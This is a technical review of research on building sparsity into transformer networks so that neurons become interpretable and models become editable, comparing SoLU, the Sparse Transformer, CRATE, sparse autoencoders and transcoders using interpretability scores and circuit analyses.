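# Built-in sparsity in neural networks as a way to interpretable neurons and editable models

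## What neurons, sparsity and model editing are

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how the network computes its answers. Most of this work starts with models that are already trained, but some researchers train networks that are sparse by design, meaning that most of the numbers in some part of the computation are zero. They hope the remaining parts will be few and specialised enough for a person to understand. Such a network might also be easier to repair, because if one part is responsible for one behaviour, an engineer could change that behaviour without affecting the rest. The research deals mostly with language models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer.

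### Neurons in an MLP layer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") process each token separately through one wide hidden layer. If $x$ is the residual stream as it enters an MLP layer, it leaves as $x + y$, where

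$$y = V_{out}\, f(V_{in}\, x)$$

$V_{in}$ and $V_{out}$ are matrices of weights learned during training, and $f$ is a function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. It owns one row of $V_{in}$ and one column of $V_{out}$. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, call these its key $k_i$ and its value $v_i$. The key is the pattern the neuron detects. The neuron's activation is $a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$, which is large when the residual stream points the same way as the key. The neuron adds its value, scaled by this activation, so the layer's output is $y = \sum_i a_i v_i$. For example, a neuron with key (1, −1) has activation 2 on the input (3, 1), so it adds twice its value vector to the stream. On (1, 3) the product is −2, which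 ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

Many current models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input rows, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{up}$, instead of one. The neuron's activation is $\sigma(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{up} \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function. This activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron twice, once per sign. At high activations, the positive half responds to roughly the direction $w_{up} + w_{gate}$ and the negative half to roughly $w_{up} - w_{gate}$, so each half again has one input pattern and one output vector.

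### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Keys in language models seldom match just one concept, which makes the models harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

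The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this in very small networks that compress a list of concepts $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then estimate the original list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. With three equally important concepts and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, where concept A gets the direction (1, 0), B gets (−0.5, 0.87) and C gets (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept back, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction and applies ReLU (with $b = 0$ for simplicity).

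| Concepts present | Dot products for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the top row are interference, which means that storing A also disturbs the readings for B and C. Because the disturbance is negative, ReLU removes it, so a concept that occurs alone is recovered exactly. When two concepts occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three occur, their readings cancel to zero.

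Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often concepts coincide. If each concept appears independently in 1 input in 100, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015 per input. Giving A and B a dimension each and dropping C produces an error of 0.01, about 66 times as much, because C is lost every time it appears. If each concept appears in half of all inputs, dropping C is better, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.56 for the triangle.

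Elhage and colleagues observed this behavior when they trained networks to represent five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more concepts than it had dimensions, because nothing removed the interference. Real layers have room for far more concepts, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

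This overlap makes individual neurons harder to interpret. If the two dimensions of the triangle are two neurons, the first responds to all three concepts and the second to both B and C. Korznikov and colleagues produced the same effect with real text. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per MLP layer of which only 8 fire on any token, and then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of those layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One of them mixed body-part words with time expressions. Each original neuron, in turn, made 80% of its contribution to about 20 of the new ones. The experiment shows that compression is enough to produce polysemantic neurons in a language model, but not that compression is why large commercial models have them.

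Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, even in networks with enough neurons to give every concept its own (reviewed in *Spectral Superposition*, 2026). If this is common, widening a network won't be enough to make each neuron represent a single concept, and training will also have to push neurons to specialise.

### Three kinds of sparsity

Sparsity is one way to apply that push, but the word covers at least three designs. All of them limit the number of non-zero entries, known as the L0, and they differ in which entries they count.

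A simple example is a layer with two inputs and four neurons. The table gives each neuron's key and its activation on the input (2, 1).

| Version | Keys (rows of $V_{in}$) | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | (1.0, −0.2), (0.1, 0.8), (−0.2, 0.9), (0.6, −0.3) | 1.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Activation sparsity: keep the top 1 | the same as in the dense version | 1.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Weight sparsity: keep half the weights | (1.0, 0), (0, 0.8), (0, 0.9), (0.6, 0) | 2.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 |
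| Expert sparsity: run 1 expert of 2 | the same, with neurons 1–2 in expert A and neurons 3–4 in expert B | 1.8, 1.0, 0, 0 |

(A real sparse network learns its weights under the constraint from early on. Trimming a finished one, as the table does, would usually wreck it.)

Activation sparsity keeps every connection, but only a few neurons are non-zero on any one input. Korznikov and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Their layer computes $V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}x))$. With K at 8, each output is a weighted sum of at most eight value vectors, and a reader can list them.

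Weight sparsity removes connections between neurons without limiting which neurons can fire. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually keep fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 remains in their sparsest models. In the table, neuron 1 now has a single input, so there is only one connection to trace back from it.

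Expert sparsity works on blocks of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one MLP layer with several smaller ones, the experts, and a small gating network that picks a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) writes the output as $\sum_j \omega_j f_j(x)$, where $f_j$ is expert $j$ and the weights $\omega = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x))$ are zero for every expert that the gate doesn't pick. Yang and colleagues point out that this sum equals one very wide MLP layer whose hidden activations are those of all the experts, each scaled by its $\omega_j$, so a mixture of experts is a wide layer with activation sparsity imposed in blocks. Every neuron inside the chosen block may still fire, as both neurons do in the table.

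The kinds of sparsity are easy to confuse, and designers often combine them. A mixture-of-experts model is weight-dense by Gao and colleagues' definition, because almost none of its weights are zero. Their own sparse-weight models also keep only 1 activation in 4, and Yang and colleagues add ReLU inside each expert to make its neurons fire less, so a good result from either group is hard to credit to one kind of sparsity alone.

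### Features learned after training

The main alternative to built-in sparsity is to leave the model as it is and look for readable units after training. Dictionary learning does this by training a second, sparse model on the first model's activations. If a network stores concepts as overlapping directions, and only a few concepts are present at once, a sparse code for its activations might recover those directions.

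The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector $x$, expands it into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second sums the feature activations, which favours using few of them, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a slightly simpler version in which the decoder is the encoder's transpose. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity with TopK.

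A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed, has the same architecture and a different target. It reads the MLP layer's input $x$ and tries to produce the MLP layer's output:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec})\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

An SAE describes what is in a vector at one point in the network, while a transcoder imitates a step of computation, which makes causes easier to trace. An SAE feature is typically a blend of many neurons, each with its own $f$, so following it back through an MLP layer soon becomes unmanageable. A transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector, as a neuron does. Leaving attention aside, the direct effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its output vector with the later feature's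 input vector, and this dot product is the same for every text.

A transcoder with TopK has the same formula as the sparse MLP layer of Korznikov and colleagues, apart from the offsets. In their model the formula is the layer itself, whereas a transcoder only approximates a layer of another model. The approximation always leaves an error, and the explanation omits whatever the original model does with that error.

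### How researchers score readability

"Readable" is a judgement, and researchers have replaced it with several measurements. Three recur throughout this literature.

The most common measure is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages that make a neuron or feature fire and writes a short description. It then uses only that description to predict where the neuron or feature will fire in new passages. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a useless description scores about 0. One of their features, described as instances of the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11. Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler test with 20 held-out passages per neuron, 10 on which it fires and 10 on which it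 does not. The score is the share of passages that the language model classifies correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5. A score of 0.55 is therefore close to guessing on this test, although it is a fair success on the correlation scale.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores features without first describing them. A judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Humans were right 65% of the time on average across 56 SAE features, and a language model's scores ranked the features similarly to the human scores (a correlation of 0.85). All of these scores depend on which passages the judge sees, and a unit that looks easy to interpret from its strongest activations can look harder to interpret from its weaker ones.

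Unlike ordinary text, chess comes with a list of right answers. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a language model that had learned to continue written records of chess games without seeing a board. Because the moves determine the position, the researchers could check each feature against facts about the board, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. With twelve kinds of piece (six white and six black) and 64 squares, there are 768 such facts.

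Their coverage score treats each feature as a yes-or-no detector, which is positive when the feature's activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Each detector is rated by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positives that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). Suppose 100 positions have a knight on f3, and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 20 other positions. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Coverage is the best F1 that any feature achieves for each fact, averaged over the facts. A score of 1 means that every fact has a perfect detector. The method works equally well on plain neurons, which is how Yang and colleagues use it. It measures only the concepts that researchers thought to list.

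The third measurement counts the connections in a circuit, which is a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A behaviour with a smaller circuit should be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that still performed well. They tested each candidate by ablation, which means switching components off. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, and the circuit still had to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The score is the number of connections left, averaged over the tasks. Their circuit for the quotation-mark task has 9 connections.

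Korznikov and colleagues ablate neurons by setting them to zero, and report two ratios. Faithfulness is the probability that the circuit alone gives to the model's predicted word, divided by the probability from the full model, and should be near 1. Completeness is the same ratio for the full model with the circuit removed, and should be near 0, so lower is better despite the name. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons has a faithfulness of 0.95 on the word "eat", and removing it cuts the word's probability to a fifth. Ablation pushes a network into states that it never enters in normal use, so it is somewhat unclear what these ratios establish.

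### What an edit is, and how to test one

An edit is a change to weights or activations meant to alter one behaviour and leave the others unchanged. Most experiments edit facts, because facts are easy to check. A fact is usually written as a subject, a relation and an object, and the edit changes the object, for example when a country has a new president.

A temporary edit changes activations by adding a vector $\Delta h$ to the residual stream while the model runs, and its effect ends when the addition stops. A permanent edit changes the weights, often $V_{out}$. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *SCAN* that the two are closely related. Replacing $V_{out}$ with $V_{out} + \Delta V$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta V a$, where $a$ is the list of neuron activations. This shift is also a vector added to the residual stream, and its size depends on which neurons are firing.

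This formula is the reason to hope that readable neurons allow clean edits. If an engineer adds a vector $\delta$ to the value of a single neuron, the layer's output changes by $a_i \delta$ on every input. If the neuron fires only for the target concept, the layer's output on other inputs stays the same. If it also fires for date formats, the edit also affects text about dates. Even a perfectly monosemantic neuron may be one of ten that carry the same fact, in which case changing it alone may achieve very little.

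Four tests detect these failures. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives an example about the employer of Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive.

- The edit works. Given "Tim Cook, who works for", the model names the new employer. Under the strict rule in that paper, its next 50 tokens must include the new answer and never revert to the old one.
- It holds under rewording, such as "Tim Cook, who is employed by".
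- It spares related cases. Kevan Parekh also works for Apple, and the model should go on placing him there.
- General ability survives: the model can still reason, do arithmetic and answer unrelated questions as well as before.

The literature has several names for these. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, call the first three reliability, generalization and locality. They define the first two as the share of prompts on which the edited model's top answer is the new one, and locality as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model answers exactly as it did before. They add portability, which measures whether the model can reason from the new fact, and note that many studies leave it out.

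The third test varies in difficulty. In one example in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), the edit concerns the programming language behind OpenCV, a software library, and the question whose answer must stay unchanged is about the head of the Spanish Inquisition. Even an imprecise edit would probably pass that test. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) has a harder version for the CounterFact dataset, with subjects that are distinct from the edited one but close to it in meaning. A locality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions went into it. To test general ability, researchers mostly run standard benchmarks before and after the edit. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses five, including Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns.

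### The two questions and the three positions

This report is about whether building sparsity into a network gives people a more readable and more accurate account of what it computes than they could get by analysing an ordinary network. It is also about whether that readability lets them change one behaviour without harming the rest.

Gao et al. and Yang et al. represent the first position, that sparsity should be part of the model's design, so that the units people read are the units that do the computing. Cunningham et al. and Dunefsky et al. represent the second, that people can leave the model dense and learn its readable features after training. Shabalin and Piotrowski represent the third, which has gained support since early 2026, that the neurons of ordinary models are already a good basis for reading those models if one looks only at the neurons' strongest activations.

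## The case for letting only a few neurons fire

Researchers who build activation sparsity into a model trace polysemantic neurons to two causes. The first is that a layer can have fewer neurons than useful concepts, so a layer with 1,000 neurons and 8,000 concepts has to put several concepts on each neuron. The second is that training doesn't penalize a dense layer for spreading one concept over hundreds of neurons, so widening the layer may not be enough. These researchers therefore make the layer much wider and let only a few of its neurons fire on any token.

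Capping the number of active neurons makes it harder for a layer to spread each fact across many neurons. Suppose a layer with K = 8 has to pass on three facts about a token. If each fact has its own neuron, the layer needs only three of its eight active neurons. If each fact takes ten neurons, the layer needs thirty, and TopK deletes 22 of the activations. The cap also makes it harder for one neuron to serve several concepts. A neuron that serves both body parts and dates adds the same value vector in both cases, and with only seven other neurons active, little else in the layer can correct the error. Training should therefore favour neurons that specialise.

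This argument doesn't prove that sparsity makes individual neurons interpretable. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight neurons out of 8,192, so a model could in principle use the combinations as a code in which no single neuron has a meaning of its own. Only experiments can show whether training produces such a code.

If built-in sparsity does produce readable neurons, researchers can study the model's own units instead of relying on dictionary learning, which trains a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find features in the first model's activations. The SAE adds uncertainty. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an SAE has no feature for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge, nobody can tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never had it. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts also learn different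 features.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt at this, from the AI company Anthropic, used competition between neurons instead of a hard cap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP layer's activation function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Softmax turns this list into positive shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest inputs. Each neuron's activation therefore depends on how its input compares with the others. The input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The input (4, 0, 0, 0), concentrated on one neuron, passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

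SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more readable, but models using it predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. With it, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

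To measure interpretability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that made it fire strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. One neuron fired on the word "die" only in German text, and another on numbers only when they counted people. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that large models may have subtler concepts that raters miss in a minute or two, or that SoLU's effect may weaken with size.

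They also worried that the LayerNorm had let superposition back in. LayerNorm gives the same output if its whole input is multiplied by any positive number. A pattern spread over many neurons, which SoLU shrinks, can therefore return to full size when no single neuron is firing strongly. The algebra makes this plain:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\, e^{x})$$

The LayerNorm cancels out the denominator of the softmax, which does the suppressing. One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but performance also dropped without LayerNorm and recovered with it, which fits the same explanation. If this explanation is correct,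 SoLU made some concepts easier to read and hid others in small activations that a researcher could easily overlook.

In a later note, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their readability test as well. Strong activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly, and a design that makes strong activations easier to interpret may leave weaker ones as mixed as before. So the rise from 35% to 60% is evidence about strong activations only.

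### Equal performance, different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes a setting where readable neurons don't reduce performance, although the trouble with SoLU suggests they always do. The networks had to recover 512 artificial features from a random compression into 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. Because the researchers made the features, they could check each neuron directly. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to the 512 features, presented one at a time.

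Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss (prediction error) at different learning rates, but with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate in one comparison, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, most neurons fired for a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input before the ReLU, so a negative one works as a threshold that blocks weak signals, which are mostly interference from other features, and lets the neuron fire only on a strong match. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neurons fired and training had nothing to adjust, so they let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried,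 with about the same loss. Penalising the sum of the activations, a more standard way to get sparsity, worked about as well.

Wider layers also had more monosemantic neurons. In layers with more neurons than features, networks that started with negative biases reached a slightly lower loss than those that didn't, but in layers of 256 to 512 neurons their loss was slightly higher.

The method had limits even in this simple setting. Networks with 64 input dimensions always kept 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together slightly raised the estimate of every feature. As more features occurred at once, polysemantic neurons replaced the monosemantic ones, almost none of which were left when about 128 features were present. On a harder task involving absolute values, starting with negative biases was not enough by itself. Removing connections at random to make wide layers more efficient raised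 the loss substantially.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a related result for MLPs with 4,096 neurons trained on clustered data. Many neurons specialised in one cluster, and a substantial fraction of those were monosemantic, meaning more than half of their squared activation came from that cluster. In two experiments, keeping only the selected neurons and refitting the output weights recovered most of the full network's performance. The threshold for monosemanticity is far lower than Jermyn and colleagues' 99.9%, so the result is stronger evidence that neurons specialise in one cluster than that they respond only to it.

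Both papers weaken the claim that networks need polysemantic neurons to perform well. Neither provides much evidence about language, where nobody has a list of the true features.

### Layers derived from sparse coding

A more mathematical approach is to start from sparse coding, the problem of rebuilding a vector from as few stored patterns as possible, and derive the layer from it. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, did this with CRATE, a design that earlier researchers had developed for images. In place of the MLP layer, CRATE has a block that carries out two steps of a standard sparse-coding algorithm. If $z$ is the vector entering the block and $D$ is a matrix with one column per neuron, the activations are

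$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^T z - \eta\lambda)$$

$$a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_1 + \eta D^T(z - D a_1) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

and the block's output is $D a_2$. The product $D a_1$ is a first attempt to rebuild $z$, so $z - D a_1$ is whatever the attempt missed. The second step raises the neurons whose patterns match this remainder. Both steps subtract a small constant, $\eta\lambda$, from every neuron, and ReLU turns those that fall below zero off.

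Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2, an ordinary transformer, using automated interpretability scores on the correlation scale. They used three versions of the test with different passages.

| Layers | Model | Strongest and random passages | Random passages only | Short passages at many activation levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CRATE | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| 1 | GPT-2 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.142 |
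| 6 | CRATE | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.104 |
| 6 | GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.085 |
| 12 | CRATE | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.089 |
| 12 | GPT-2 | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.087 |

The headline figure, a relative improvement of 103%, comes from the random passages at six layers, where the score rises from a very low 0.031 to 0.064. At 12 layers, two of the three gains almost disappear, and with one layer GPT-2 does better on every version. The scores are low partly because a small language model made the predictions. A larger one generally gave higher scores.

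CRATE also predicted text less well than GPT-2, and at the larger sizes it had about two-thirds as many parameters. Bai and Ma argue that CRATE's weaker predictions don't explain its better interpretability scores, because its neurons became easier to interpret as training continued and its loss fell.

A bigger problem for this argument is that CRATE's activations are denser than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma reply that the two aren't comparable, because CRATE's activations encode the whole representation of a token, while GPT-2's encode only an update to it. That may be right, but then CRATE can't be evidence that neurons become readable because fewer of them fire.

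### The Sparse Transformer

The cleanest test so far is the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues. In SoLU, LayerNorm could scale suppressed activations back up. The Sparse Transformer's TopK step prevents this by setting every neuron outside the top K to exactly zero.

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained 35 versions of it on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by a larger language model, using the same random seed and data order each time. They tried seven MLP layer sizes, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and set K to 8, 16, 32 or 64, or left it out to get a dense model.

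A hard cap on how many neurons can fire may leave some of them permanently inactive, or dead. A neuron that never makes the top K adds nothing to the output, so it gets no training signal and can't improve. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers gave new random weights to neurons that had fired on fewer than 5 tokens in a million. This worked well except in the widest models, where 23% of neurons were still dead at K = 8. The main experiments used 8,192 neurons per layer with K = 8, so about one neuron in a thousand fires on any token. In this model, 3.5% of neurons are dead. The extra width made up for the small K, and the model predicts text about as well as a dense one with 1,024 neurons per layer.

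They then scored 100 random neurons from each of four models with their 20-passage test, on which guessing scores about 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share sorted correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

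The descriptions correctly sorted about 17 in 20 passages for the sparse model and about 12 in 20 for the dense model with the same loss. The third row separates the effect of having more neurons from the effect of capping how many fire. Making the dense model eight times wider raised the score by only 0.06, and the intervals overlap. Adding the cap at the same width raised it by another 0.20. In this model, at least, most of the benefit comes from the cap.

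All four rows give scores for neurons, not for the SAE features that many researchers would read instead in a dense model. The table is therefore strong evidence that the cap makes neurons more readable, but it doesn't show that a sparse model is easier to read than a dense model with a good SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for every one. One fires when a story reaches its moral ("learned a hard lesson"), another on loud noises, and another on dizziness from spinning. Some are less specific when they fire weakly. A neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At a tenth of its peak activation, it also fires on "it" in "Lily didn't like it" and "that" in "she heard that her older brother". The scoring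 test mostly misses such cases because it picks passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. TopK keeps only the largest activations, but it doesn't guarantee that a weak activation it keeps has the same meaning as a strong one.

### The circuit for "eat"

Readable neurons are more useful if they combine into readable computations. For example, an 11-neuron circuit predicts "eat" as the next word in "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on that probability, then added them to the circuit until the circuit alone came within 5% of the full model's probability.

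Of the 11 neurons, some in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others, in the first two layers, respond to a character's hunger and to the fact that the character has a name. Neurons in the last three layers pass on the prediction that a verb comes next and directly raise the probability of "eat". Together, these neurons lead the model to predict a verb about eating when a named, hungry character is looking for something to do.

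To check the label on the hunger neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while unrelated verbs such as "spin", "point" and "wonder" became more likely. This fits the label, because the neuron affects eating and not verbs in general. But the test is rather extreme, since an activation after a ReLU is never negative and the model never enters this state on its own.

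The circuit contains only 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons, largely because the cap lets at most 40 neurons fire on one token. The search is therefore among a few hundred firings over the whole prompt. In a control, switching off 11 random neurons barely changed the probability of "eat". This is expected if they were drawn from the whole model, because nearly all of them would have been silent on this prompt anyway. The circuit also includes only MLP neurons. It leaves out the attention layers, which have to carry the information about hunger from "hungry" to the end of the sentence.

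Circuits of at most 50 neurons reached the same standard on 14 of 15 further prompts. Across all 16 prompts, the circuits that reached it had a median of 12 neurons, ranging from 3 for "She brushed her hair and looked in the" (mirror) to 49 for "She put on her shoes and ran out the" (door). These are easy predictions, since the model already gave the next word a probability of at least 80% in every case.

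Small circuits could reproduce a prediction but did not account for all of its causes. With the three "mirror" neurons switched off, the model still gave the word 90% of its original probability, and switching off a circuit of 20 neurons left 63%. For "She opened the book and started to" (read), removing 20 neurons left 38%. Other neurons evidently support the same words, so switching off a small circuit would often fail to remove the behaviour.

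### Compressing the sparse layer

Because the sparse model's neurons are mostly readable, researchers can use it to study how readable neurons become polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues also use it to test how well SAEs and transcoders recover known neurons. For their compression experiment, they trained a dense student layer only to match the outputs of the middle MLP layer, the teacher. The student had an eighth as many neurons and no cap on how many could fire. It matched the teacher fairly well, with a normalised error of about 8%.

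Each student neuron corresponded to about 150 teacher neurons, and each teacher neuron to about 20 student neurons. This amount of mixing fits the compression factor of 8, since 20 times 8 is 160, which is close to 150. The student neuron that mixed body-part words with time expressions also mixed in two other unrelated patterns, verbs after "they" and the words "again" and "in" after "together".

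Teacher neurons that often fired together tended to be mixed into the same student neurons. Each student neuron's key and value also resembled a weighted average of the keys and values of the teacher neurons it drew on. The cosine similarity between the average and the student neuron's actual weights, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

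A narrow dense layer can imitate a wide sparse one, and when it does, it overlaps the wide layer's concepts in roughly the way the superposition hypothesis predicts. This is good evidence for part of that hypothesis. The concepts came from training on text, whereas earlier demonstrations used invented features.

The experiment can't show that ordinary models work this way, because it gave the student a wide sparse layer to copy, and so a set of sparse concepts to compress. An ordinary model learns directly from text and may never compute anything equivalent to a larger sparse network. The experiment also changes two things at once, since the student is narrower than the teacher and lacks the cap. A dense student with all 8,192 neurons would have separated the two effects, but the researchers report only the narrow one. Their scores suggest that the cap matters a great deal, because the dense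 model with 8,192 neurons per layer was still hard to read. A defender of superposition could answer that even children's stories require more than 8,192 concepts per layer. Neurons may also become polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them for every concept, as Lecomte and colleagues argued.

### Larger models

The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' small model pick out phrases, characters' states and storytelling conventions. The researchers say that a model this size cannot represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or long-range connections. Readable neurons would probably be most valuable in those cases, but those also seem to be the cases where single neurons are least likely to match concepts that people have words for.

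Takahashi and colleagues tried a similar cap on larger models, with up to 24 layers, trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied TopK to the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons, so the units they interpret are entries in the running vector for each token. In their largest model, each layer keeps 64 of 2,048 entries active, except the last two layers, which are dense. They introduced the cap gradually over the first fifth of training.

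The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Entropy is lower when fewer words account for most of the activation. It was around 9.4 in the early layers of the dense models and 8 to 9 near the output, compared with 6 to 7 throughout the capped models. Some of this fall is automatic, because a unit that is zero on most tokens can't respond to as many words. More persuasive evidence came from following one unit through training. At first it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all of them. Raising its activation made the model continue "Once upon a time" with text about power plants and engines. Raising a unit for numbers was less successful, because the model produced a string of number words instead of a story.

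The capped model was also much weaker. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option questions from school science exams, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences from the dense model as just a few points, which is true on some of their benchmarks but not on ARC-Easy.

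## The case for splitting the network into many small experts

The Sparse Transformer gets readable neurons from wide layers, but it has to compute the inputs of all 8,192 neurons before TopK can pick the strongest eight. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the computation, even though no more neurons fire. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of this computation by choosing a few blocks of neurons first and computing only those.

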